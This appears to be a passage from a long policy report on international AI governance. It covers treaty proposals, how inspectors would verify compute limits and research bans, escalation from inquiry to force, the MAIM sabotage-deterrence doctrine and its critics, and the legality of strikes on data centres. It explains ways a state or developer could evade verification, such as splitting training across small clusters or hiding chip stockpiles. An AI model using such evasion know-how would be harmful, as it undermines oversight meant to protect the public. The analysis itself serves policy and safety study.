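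A project like this would legally prevent domestic holdouts such as Meta from training frontier models outside it. China is much less likely to join, because it could only be a minority investor in a US-controlled project. If China refused, two large blocs might race instead of several companies. Forethought also wants the project to fund training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it has enough of a lead to slow down later. If the project used its lead to go faster instead, the world would have been safer without it. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt a joint laboratory from their treaty, which seems wise given that risk.

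In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes a smaller change. Companies would keep developing AGI under their host government's rules, but people, companies and governments everywhere could buy shares in them. A Chinese fund with a large stake in an American developer would profit if that developer succeeded, so China would have less reason to race or sabotage it. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company, and some of the company's data centres could be abroad, where other governments could seize them if the host government broke its promise.

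Owning shares does not necessarily bring much control. In Bostrom's example, 1% of the shares carry 1,000 votes each and the rest carry one, which gives that 1% of shares 91% of the votes. Bostrom admits that this degree of participation is "certainly not enough" to make US rivals abandon their own projects, because a government that fears for its security wants the technology as well as the dividends. Foreign investment might make a treaty easier to reach but cannot replace it.

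| Proposal | What it would stop | Who decides | Terms for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 operations and some research | A US–China council | No AI chips or chipmaking machines |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Models that fail an audit | National AI safety institutes | Trade and shared benefits for joining |
| Belfield | Frontier training without official approval | National regulators, certified by an international agency | No advanced chips |
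| Forethought | Frontier training outside a joint project | Member states; the US alone on most matters | Benefits if they stop frontier training, no AI trade if they don't |
| Bostrom | Whatever the host government forbids | Shareholders and the host government | Freedom to buy shares |

### Checking what the chips are doing

Every proposal that limits training depends on states being able to check each other's compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets out how two governments that distrust each other could do this.

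Each government first declares its AI chips and where they are. Inspectors visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips. Next, the inspectors set aside sites that are too small for a large training run. This gets riskier as developers learn to train across several sites, because a handful of 5,000-chip clusters could then replace one big data centre.

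The hardest step is distinguishing training from ordinary use at the remaining sites. The operator logs every job its chips do, and inspectors verify enough of the log to show that the unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden training run. How much they must verify depends on the limit. The table assumes a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents over 30 days (3 million chip-days), 40% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic.

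| Limit on training | Chip-days needed to reach it | Share of the site's month | Time for an isolated group of 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 1.5 million | 50% | 32 years |
| 10^25 | 150,000 | 5% | 3 years |
| 10^24 | 15,000 | 0.5% | 4 months |
| 10^23 | 1,500 | 0.05% | 12 days |

With a limit of 10^26, inspectors only have to account for a little over half of the site's time. With MIRI's limit of 10^24, they have to account for more than 99.5% and keep a running total, because a developer could accumulate unaccounted-for hours over several months. A stricter limit is therefore much harder to check, even at a known site.

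Inspectors could test the log by re-running some of the jobs. If someone had disguised a forbidden run as 0.5% of the site's jobs, inspectors would need to re-run about 600 random jobs for a 95% chance of catching it. They would also need a computer that both governments trusted not to leak what it was running, which Scher and Thiergart say would be difficult to achieve.

Slowing the connections between groups of chips would need less trust. A group of 128 chips could keep its fast internal links but have only a slow connection to the outside. Serving users 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, takes 0.4 megabytes a second. To train a trillion-parameter model together, several groups would have to exchange about two terabytes of updates at a time, which would take 58 days at that speed. Developers can compress these updates or send them less often, but the gap is large.

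As the last column of the table shows, this method is excellent for enforcing a limit of 10^26 but inadequate for one of 10^24, which a single group could reach in four months. It would also detect less reinforcement learning, because a model practising tasks looks much like one serving customers.

### Protecting secrets during inspections

Neither government will let the other's inspectors copy its best model or read its military files. Some protections against this are simple. The MIRI draft bars inspectors from taking storage devices out of a facility, and it allows less physical access at sensitive sites in exchange for more automatic monitoring. Others depend on new hardware, such as a secure processor attached to each AI chip. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the job its owner declared, report only whether they matched, and destroy the chip if anyone tampered with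 it.

Testing a foreign model raises the same problem, and the testers must also check that the developer has handed over the right model. Nvidia's chips already have a locked mode that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from both. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this mode would withstand a determined intelligence agency.

| Method | How ready it is |
|---|---|
| Site visits, chip counts, cameras | Usable now, with the host's permission |
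| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Usable now |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing equipment |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version |
| Chips that report on themselves and resist state hackers | Two to five years of development |
| Re-running jobs in a mutually trusted data centre | No such data centre exists yet |
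| Proof of which data trained a model | Needs more research |

These times count from when serious work starts. The estimate of two to five years dates from 2024, and a year later Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and left it unchanged. Governments could pay for this development now without agreeing on any limit. Scher and Thiergart point out that, in the meantime, inspectors can often make up for missing technology with more physical access.

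### Why research is harder to check than hardware

Developing a new AI training method takes far less hardware than using it at full scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study that found about half of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. MIRI's draft agreement would let anyone keep up to 16 undeclared H100s, so a researcher could violate the research ban while complying with the rules on chips.

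Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking such a ban. Five of them, such as having national leaders publicly tell staff to obey the agreement, make violations less likely but don't reveal them.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | AI review of their code, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans, tests for unexplained gains in ability |
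| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, monitoring of what users ask models to do, lists of approved models |
| Stopping the spread of knowledge and tools | 3 | Preventing the development or spread of AI that can do AI research; guarding algorithms and data |

Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the most promising ways to detect covert projects, and both are available today. Scher would model rewards for informants on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. At declared organisations, AI could read all the code and alert a person only when it found something suspicious, though inspectors would first have to be sure that nobody could fool it.

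Inspectors may have their best chance of detecting a covert team when it tries to use what it has discovered. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the team would eventually want to use a large cluster. If all large clusters are monitored, inspectors can search the training code for undeclared methods. This fails if the team has a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the most difficult challenge.

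The ban could be useful without stopping everyone. Scher informally guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would shrink to a gain of about 20% with effort at 10%. A compute threshold would then take nearly 13 years to become ten times too high, instead of 15 months.

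That estimate assumes that people do the research. The top companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and notice when they change jobs. Once AI can do the work, a covert project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, and has hardly any staff who might inform on it. The case for restricting research is therefore strongest before AI research is automated, which may happen soon.

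Some of these tools are also dangerous, because a government that monitors researchers' computers, vets their publications and runs sting operations against them could use the same powers on its critics. Scher acknowledges this risk and says it applies much less to whistleblowing. Cautious states could agree to start with whistleblowing and add the more intrusive methods only if the less intrusive ones failed.

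### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Both Belfield and the MIRI draft borrow heavily from nuclear treaties. The comparison is encouraging for large data centres. Belfield points out that each dual-use good that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres exceed 10 megawatts, so checking all of them would be a job of similar size.

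The nuclear model suits a high threshold for cluster size much better than a low one, because a low threshold could cover too many sites. If only 1% of the world's 20 million frontier AI chips were in clusters of 20, there would be about 10,000 such sites.

States can also cheat faster with chips than with plutonium. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, within a month if the metal is ready for use. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could finish a training run over MIRI's limit in three and a half hours. Monthly visits would be too infrequent to prevent this, so inspectors would need constant monitoring and a way to stop the chips immediately. Plutonium also leaves traces that inspectors can collect with a cotton swab, and smugglers have to move it physically, whereas they can send a stolen model anywhere online.

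The IAEA's worst failure was missing Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s, which ran while inspectors were visiting the country's declared facilities. After the programme came to light, the agency drew up an additional protocol in 1997 that lets inspectors look for undeclared material. An AI treaty that covered only declared data centres would have the same weakness as the original inspections.

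The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and North Korea left. The world has so far survived those four exceptions, but Scher and colleagues think it would not survive even one superintelligence. If they are right, an AI agreement with the same success rate would fail, even though that rate counts as good in nuclear policy.

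The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the wrong model for an AI agreement between the United States and China, the two states that most need inspecting. It lets five states, including both of them, keep their nuclear weapons, and its inspections are mainly of other countries. The US–Soviet missile treaties are better precedents, because both sides gave up weapons they already had and accepted inspections despite trusting each other very little. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each side could keep inspectors outside one of the other's factories and weigh the vehicles that left. Under the 1991 START treaty, the two sides carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years.

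### Where the talks stand

The United States and China agreed on a hotline for AI incidents in September 2026. A year earlier, Scher and colleagues had listed hotlines among the steps that governments could take immediately. A hotline does not limit what either country builds, but it could stop an accident from becoming a crisis, for example if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers and Beijing took it for an attack.

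It is unclear who would have authority to act on a call. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither China nor the US has one institution clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models. In China, at least eight ministries, agencies and military bodies have an interest in the subject. In the US, evaluation is voluntary and several agencies are competing to lead it. Each government could fix this on its own before the two agree on anything else.

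China says the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI and that developing countries should have an equal say and equal access. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. This position is compatible with a treaty on catastrophic risks but not with one that mainly denies chips to outsiders. The US government has been hostile to any centralised governance of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected international control of AI. Neither country signed the Paris Call.

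The US and China agree more on technical matters than on institutions. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* finds the strongest agreement on testing models before release. It also finds a similar compute threshold in a Chinese standards framework and in the US draft bill of June 2026. As a common reference point, it suggests a band of 10^26 to 10^27 operations, combined with abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. A threshold that high would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models, so the governments would also have to apply the abilities test on its own. But this is the only range in which inspectors could check compliance using methods that are nearly ready.

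On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it. A year is enough for a framework convention, which sets general aims and leaves binding limits for later. The danger is that those limits may take many years. Governments adopted the UN's climate convention in 1992, and its first binding targets did not come into force until 2005.

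Negotiators can move faster if they leave out whatever they cannot yet check. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, and less than seven weeks later they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because those were hard to detect. A similar AI treaty could require inspections at the largest data centres and joint approval for the largest training runs, and leave research and small clusters for later. The gap would matter, as it did after 1963, when both countries went on testing underground until the 1990s.

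## Escalating when a developer or a state refuses

Some developers will refuse every request, and some states will stay out of any treaty. Other governments then have to decide how much pressure to apply, from a private question to an air strike. The strongest measures can themselves cause disasters, so the order in which a government tries its options matters a great deal.

### From a private question to force

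| Measure | Who may lawfully use it | Evidence needed | Speed | Reversible? | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private inquiry | Anyone | A reasonable concern | Days | Yes | An answer, silence or better concealment |
| Help or shared benefits | Developers, investors and governments, within antitrust and export law | Little | Weeks to months | Mostly, but nobody can take back shared knowledge | Bargaining for more |
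| Public warning | Anyone, within the law on secrets and defamation | Facts fit to publish | Days | Partly | Denial, or a faster race |
| Regulatory order or injunction | A regulator or court with jurisdiction | Whatever the statute or court requires | Hours to months | Yes, on appeal | A lawsuit or a move abroad |
| Seizure or emergency powers | The home government, if a law allows it | Serious and immediate danger | Hours | Yes for hardware, no for lost time | A lawsuit and political protest |
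| Sanctions | Any state over its own trade; the UN Security Council for all states | A political judgement, ideally with published evidence | Months to years | Yes, slowly | Counter-sanctions and self-reliance |
| Covert disruption | States only, and often doubtful even then | Strong intelligence about the project | Months to prepare | Rarely in full | Retaliation, secrecy, stronger defences |
| Force | States, with consent, UN authority or a right of self-defence | Near-certainty of a grave and imminent danger | Hours, once prepared | No | War |

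A government dealing with a company on its own soil should rarely need more than emergency powers, because police can enter the company's premises. It has no such powers over a foreign state. If questions, offers and warnings fail, its remaining options are sanctions, which are slow, and sabotage, which could start a war. Treaty inspections are useful partly because they give it another option.

Offers can delay even a hostile state's programme. In 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted until late 2002, when the deal collapsed over US evidence that North Korea was secretly trying to enrich uranium.

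Sanctions are usually too slow for AI. The UN first imposed them on Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006, and Iran accepted strict limits in July 2015. Between those dates, Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000.

A public warning should focus on a project's carelessness, because news of a rival's progress can make a race riskier. Officials who start with mild measures can prepare stronger ones before the mild ones fail. For example, lawyers can draft a court order while officials wait for the developer's answer.

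### Why cheap information comes first

A government should act only if the expected harm prevented (the chance that the project is dangerous × the chance that action stops it × the harm) exceeds the cost of acting. For illustration, if those chances are 0.1 and 0.5, the harm is 1,000 and acting costs 30, the net benefit is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 − 30 = 20.

If we add an inspection that costs 1, it moves the first figure to either 0.3 or 0.02. The two results must average 0.1 when weighted by their probabilities, so the worrying result, 0.3, has a two-in-seven chance.

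| | How often | Chance of danger | Net gain from acting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | – | 0.1 | 20 | Act |
| Worrying inspection | 2 in 7 | 0.3 | 120 | Act |
| Reassuring inspection | 5 in 7 | 0.02 | −20 | Leave the project alone |

The expected gain with an inspection is 2/7 × 120 − 1, or about 33. The inspection helps because, five times in seven, it prevents an intervention that would have done more harm than good. It doesn't make intervention more effective.

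An inspection is useful only if its result could change the decision. Acting is the better choice here whenever the chance of danger is above 0.06 (30 divided by 500). If the inspection could only change the estimate to 0.15 or 0.08, the government would act either way and the inspection would waste money.

The delay can also outweigh the benefit of inspecting. If the project advances while inspectors work, and the chance of stopping it falls from 0.5 to below about 0.34, acting without an inspection becomes the better choice. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes one way the chance could fall. Once a dangerous model exists, containing it means controlling all the hardware that could run it, which is much harder than controlling training.

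Governments can also choose to rush. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, less than four months after UN weapons inspectors had returned, and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. A government can avoid some of the time pressure by asking early, or by ordering a short pause while inspectors work. In the example, a pause that kept the chance of success at 0.5 would be worth up to 13.

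Refusing inspection is evidence that a project is dangerous, but weaker evidence than it may seem. If eight in ten dangerous projects refuse inspection and three in ten harmless ones do, a refusal raises the probability that a project is dangerous from 10% to 23%. That is enough to justify a measure costing 30, but one costing 150 would require a probability of 30%.

This kind of calculation is risky to rely on when the harm is enormous. If the harm were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, a 0.006% chance of danger would be enough to justify acting, and a frightened government could use that to defend attacking almost anyone. A strike could also start a nuclear war, so the harm from acting may be enormous too. It seems safer to require a fixed standard of evidence for any violent measure, regardless of the calculated result.

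### Court orders and emergency powers

In the United States, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours and without hearing the developer, but the order normally lasts no more than 14 days. A preliminary injunction lasts longer, but the Supreme Court held in 2008 that it requires proof that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. A judge would therefore probably refuse to stop a project with a 10% chance of being dangerous, even though stopping it was worthwhile in the example. Congress could fix this by setting a lower standard of proof for catastrophic risks.

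US presidents cannot seize something just because they think it is dangerous. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills during the Korean War without a law from Congress. The main US emergency law on economic threats covers only threats that come largely from abroad, so it would be a poor fit for an American developer. *The Law of Stop* (2026) concludes that no US instrument written specifically for AI settles how to stop a running system.

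China's formal preparations are better. Its regulators can suspend or delist chatbots and services that use recommendation algorithms or deepfakes. Its Emergency Response Law divides a crisis into prevention, early warning, response and recovery, and a Chinese standards committee has adopted these four stages for AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says that much of the technical work remains, and suggests that developers announce in advance which test results would trigger which precautions.

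The physical part of a shutdown is fairly simple if the AI runs only in known data centres, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). Officials still need to know in advance who can cut the power at each large site and what else runs there. Deleting a model's weights is irreversible, unlike switching off the chips, so an emergency order should stop the work but preserve the weights and records so that investigators can examine them and a court can return them.

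### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

None of these powers works against a foreign government. The best-known plan for that case is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now heads AI at Meta. Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage any project that bids for AI dominance, to deter each other from trying.

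The argument is that the only state with superintelligence might be able to disarm even nuclear-armed rivals, and would endanger them anyway if it lost control of the system. Its rivals therefore can't safely let it finish, whatever it promises. They also have the means to interfere, because frontier AI depends on a fragile supply chain, laboratories with poor security and huge data centres that are hard to put underground. A state that expects sabotage has less to gain from racing, so it should hold back.

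Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state acts before a rival's AI project succeeds, starting with covert sabotage and moving to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but under that doctrine nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues think something like this will happen by default, and they want to make it less chaotic. Under their proposal, states would tell each other which steps they would take and when, discuss red lines, and accept inspections. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals panicked. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists measures a supporter of MAIM might recommend, including data centres far from cities and a limit on cybersecurity. But a laboratory that leaves itself open to foreign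 spies is also easier for criminals to steal from.

### Would the threat work?

Some critics doubt the first premise. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question whether one country would gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a few months could become an overwhelming lead once AI does the research. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats the idea that superintelligence would invite a disarming preventive strike as an example of hype.

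Red lines have caused more argument. The main one proposed is fully autonomous AI research. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which compares the plan with seven conditions for successful deterrence, objects that this line comes very late and that a rival could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give other states months or years to respond, and that a vague line can still deter. US generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, for example, and no state seems willing to test how devastating it would have to be.

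Events in 2026 support the critics on this point. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could conclude only that the July models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make a similar judgement from much worse evidence, and a decision to go to war might depend on it.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects to MAIM mainly because of this poor visibility. Hendrycks and colleagues would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but MIRI points out that this is circular, because nobody can enforce a red line unless they can already see when a rival crosses it. The reply is that secrecy would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't make the threat more usable in the years before inspections begin.

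Sabotage might also achieve too little. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Developers can restart a sabotaged training run from a saved copy. According to MIRI, even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected.

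A simple calculation shows how long a partial success would delay the project, assuming that algorithms become six times as efficient each year and that the project can't replace its lost chips.

| Share of chips destroyed | Time to regain the same effective computing power |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.6 months |
| 59% | 6 months |
| 83% | 12 months |
| 90% | 15 months |

As with export controls, the real delay would be somewhat longer because research itself needs chips. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even incomplete sabotage helps, because the rival has to spend money on protection instead of research, and if it refuses to negotiate, it confirms what others feared.

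A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so the threat of an attack on the project gives it little reason to stop. A rival would have to threaten something the state values more than the project. MIRI considers such threats much more dangerous because they mean punishing a country instead of disabling its AI.

The most serious criticism is that MAIM could cause the war it is meant to prevent. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studied the other with near-paranoid intensity. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why the nuclear balance is steadier. A nuclear power gains by striking first only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / π, where π is the chance of disarming the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation and I is a loss it suffers either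 way. With D at 1,000 and I at 10, the prize must exceed about 122 if π is 90%, but 9,100 if π is 10%. Missile submarines keep π low. The loser of a race to a controlled superintelligence would have no comparable way to retaliate, so it is under more pressure to act early.

Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race, and that agreed steps and regular talks would reduce it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also supports deterrence, because it would slow both sides down. But the paper warns that if better defences ruled out quiet sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left.

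Delaney treats China as the country that might attack. He estimates a 70% chance that China would expect a US superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay US development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. Raising or lowering each estimate by ten points changes the result to 39% or 15%. Even 39% is too low to justify relying on MAIM, though both governments should plan for this outcome even if its chance is only 15%.

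Mazarr would have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and make their societies and data centres harder to cripple. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would justify a war. The sudden acceleration in 2026 makes that assumption less safe. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience over trying to restrict the pace of AI. A promise not to attack fits well with a treaty, but hiding and scattering data centres would make a treaty much harder to verify, so a government that hopes for inspections later should be careful about how it protects its data centres now.

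### The multi-sovereign version

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would turn MAIM from a stand-off between rivals into an institution. States would concentrate most frontier computing in a few remote facilities under a new international body. If a member broke the rules, the body could cut off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. Each step would need a larger share of the vote. Perhaps 30% of members acting together could also switch off chips, and a state with the means could attack a facility alone as a last resort.

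| | MAIM | Multi-sovereign strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a project | Any rival able to sabotage it | The international body, a large minority of members, or one state |
| How they know about it | Spying at first, then inspections | Constant monitoring of shared facilities |
| What has to exist first | Very little | A body that controls most frontier computing |
| Worst failure | A war over a misread project | A captured institution, or a mistaken strike by one member |

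Constant monitoring would solve much of MAIM's visibility problem. The low voting threshold would also stop a great power from vetoing action against itself, which MIRI's draft treaty would allow.

The right to act alone is harder to defend, because the most alarmed state would make the decision. If each of 20 members had an independent 5% chance of wrongly wanting to stop a harmless project, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would want to, but only a 0.03% chance that at least six would, the number needed to use the collective switch. The second figure is too low because real governments share intelligence and can panic together, but the collective switch is still far less likely to be used wrongly.

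The weakest part of this proposal is its plan for getting the system adopted. European states, especially France and Britain, would announce deliberately vague thresholds for intervention to pressure the United States and China to join. The United States might not believe such a threat from an ally, or might believe it and retaliate. The proposal leaves open whether the threat would do more good than harm.

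### What international law allows

The UN Charter bans states from threatening or using force against each other, except with the consent of the state concerned, with Security Council authorisation, or in self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen apply these rules to China's AI programme in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* and conclude that developing AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent attack, so it would not justify force in self-defence. The United States and China can both veto Security Council resolutions, so the Council would never authorise force against either. It could authorise force against a third country, but only if no permanent member vetoed it.

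Article XII of a draft treaty published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats the development of superintelligence anywhere as a threat to all, and says self-defence may require acting first. Declaring this in a treaty would not settle whether acting first is lawful, because the UN Charter prevails over any conflicting treaty. Members might be able to consent in advance to action on their own territory. The African Union's founding treaty has a clause of this kind for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. But countries that never joined the treaty would not have given this consent.

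The law on sabotage is less clear. Corn and Jensen think that corrupting a rival's training data would probably not amount to force, and that a carefully limited operation could be lawful. It would become unlawful intervention if it coerced the other state on a matter that state is entitled to decide for itself. This is a problem for MAIM, whose purpose is to make a rival change its AI policy. An open threat may be harder to defend legally than secret sabotage, though it is safer in one respect because it gives the rival a chance to back down.

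A physical attack on a data centre would also have to satisfy the laws of war. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged soon afterwards. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) calls this the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centres. Fortune (2026) reported failures in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region, and the sites in the Emirates were still not working normally on 11 March.

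The strikes support the claim that data centres are vulnerable, though the attacker was already at war and neither target country had nuclear weapons. They also show how much besides AI such an attack disrupts. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a data centre is a lawful target only if it contributes to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. In case of doubt, the attacker must treat it as civilian. A data centre does not become a lawful target just because a military model was once trained there. A commander who attacked one to prevent a superintelligence that might exist next year would have trouble showing a definite advantage.

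UNIDIR adds that a war could spread because militaries may rely on computing in neutral countries. AGI projects pose the same risk, since a strike on chips that a Chinese developer rents in Malaysia would be an attack on Malaysia.

### When the intervener wants to win

A state that sabotages a rival's project while continuing its own may just be trying to win the race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions that motivate racing, above all that superintelligence brings decisive military power, also make it extremely dangerous. Racing raises the risk of war, of losing control of the AI and of damaging democracy at home. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. The best evidence of an intervening state's motives is therefore whether it restrains its own project.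 Delaney expects the United States would be more willing to settle if China stopped racing than if it attacked American projects and kept building.

Governments can misuse milder powers too. In early 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic, the US government classified the company as a "supply chain risk". The defence secretary still planned to keep Claude in military systems for up to six months, so the label seems to have been more than a judgement about danger. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* accuses the United States of treating the ban on force as optional, from Venezuela to Iran. Governments that share this view would probably doubt that a US strike was about AI safety.

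Published criteria for intervention make misuse easier to recognise, provided they apply equally to the intervener's own projects. Article XII has some good rules of this kind. Before intervening, a state must normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. When it acts, it must name its targets publicly and state its conditions for stopping. It may not use the action to annex territory or change a government.

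The article is weaker on independent evidence, because the acting state decides whether the evidence is credible and a council reviews the action only afterwards. A standing panel of technical experts from uninvolved countries could examine the evidence before the state acts. In an emergency the panel might have only a day or two, so it would need security clearances and secure premises beforehand.

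Appeals also have to be quick. A domestic emergency order could lapse after 14 days unless a court renewed it, as restraining orders do. States have no automatic court of appeal, because the International Court of Justice hears a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. A treaty would therefore have to provide for appeals in advance. Governments could also compensate developers they stop or inspect without good reason. In the earlier example, paying 5 after every reassuring inspection would reduce the expected gain from 33 to 30, which is still better than acting without inspecting.

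Finally, a developer or state needs a way to have restrictions lifted. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests rules that would also suit an outside project. Any member of staff could trigger a short pause, longer pauses would need more senior approval, and training would resume only after the technical team had presented a safety case, a documented argument that the risk was tolerable. A government that shuts down a developer could tell it which tests it must pass to resume and who will judge them. For states, the 2015 Iran deal offers a precedent. It lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme, but allowed the sanctions to return without a vote that Russia or China could veto. A state has more reason to admit inspectors, and less reason to hide its chips, if accepting inspections would let it regain chips it has lost than if it expects to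 lose them for good.

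## Dealing with small groups, open-weight models and hidden projects

A government has leverage over a large developer because the developer needs chips, customers and licences, and is easy to locate. A private group may have no customers or office, and it can start from another company's open-weight model. It can also use published research, divide its training among several sites, or move to a country that won't interfere.

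### Three problems that need different measures

Small and hidden projects pose several different dangers, though people often treat them as one. A small group that reaches the frontier first, a small group that copies it months later and a state that hides a large project each need different things, so stopping them takes different measures.

| Problem | What the project needs | What still works | What mostly fails |
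|---|---|---|---|
| A small group reaches the frontier first | Huge computing power, a far more efficient method or stolen weights | Chip tracking, checks on cloud customers, security at leading developers | Compute thresholds, if the method is efficient enough |
| A small group copies the frontier later | A published model and a few chips | Conditions on releasing weights, limits on distillation, better defences | Chip tracking and data centre inspections |
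| A state hides a large project | Thousands of chips, power, staff and secrecy | Chip tracking, satellites, informants, treaty inspections | Domestic law, liability, voluntary pledges |

A small group is unlikely to train the world's best model unless it finds a method nobody else has. It could more plausibly steal one. *The Closing Window* puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Better security at the leading developers would therefore probably reduce this risk more than searching for secret laboratories.

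A state can afford many more chips, but it may have trouble replacing them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when an agreement begins. A state that kept a secret stockpile would then be stuck with ageing hardware. But a state that expects an agreement has a reason to build up its stockpile first.

### How far open models trail the frontier

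Copying depends on how soon somebody releases an open-weight model as good as the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this delay for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

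Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects similar estimates for hacking and for overall ability.

| Measured by | Ability | Period or date | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

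The gap appears to be closing in AISI's figures but not in Epoch AI's, so there is no clear trend. The gap may also be larger than most tests show. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. This may be because developers train their models to do well on tests they can see.

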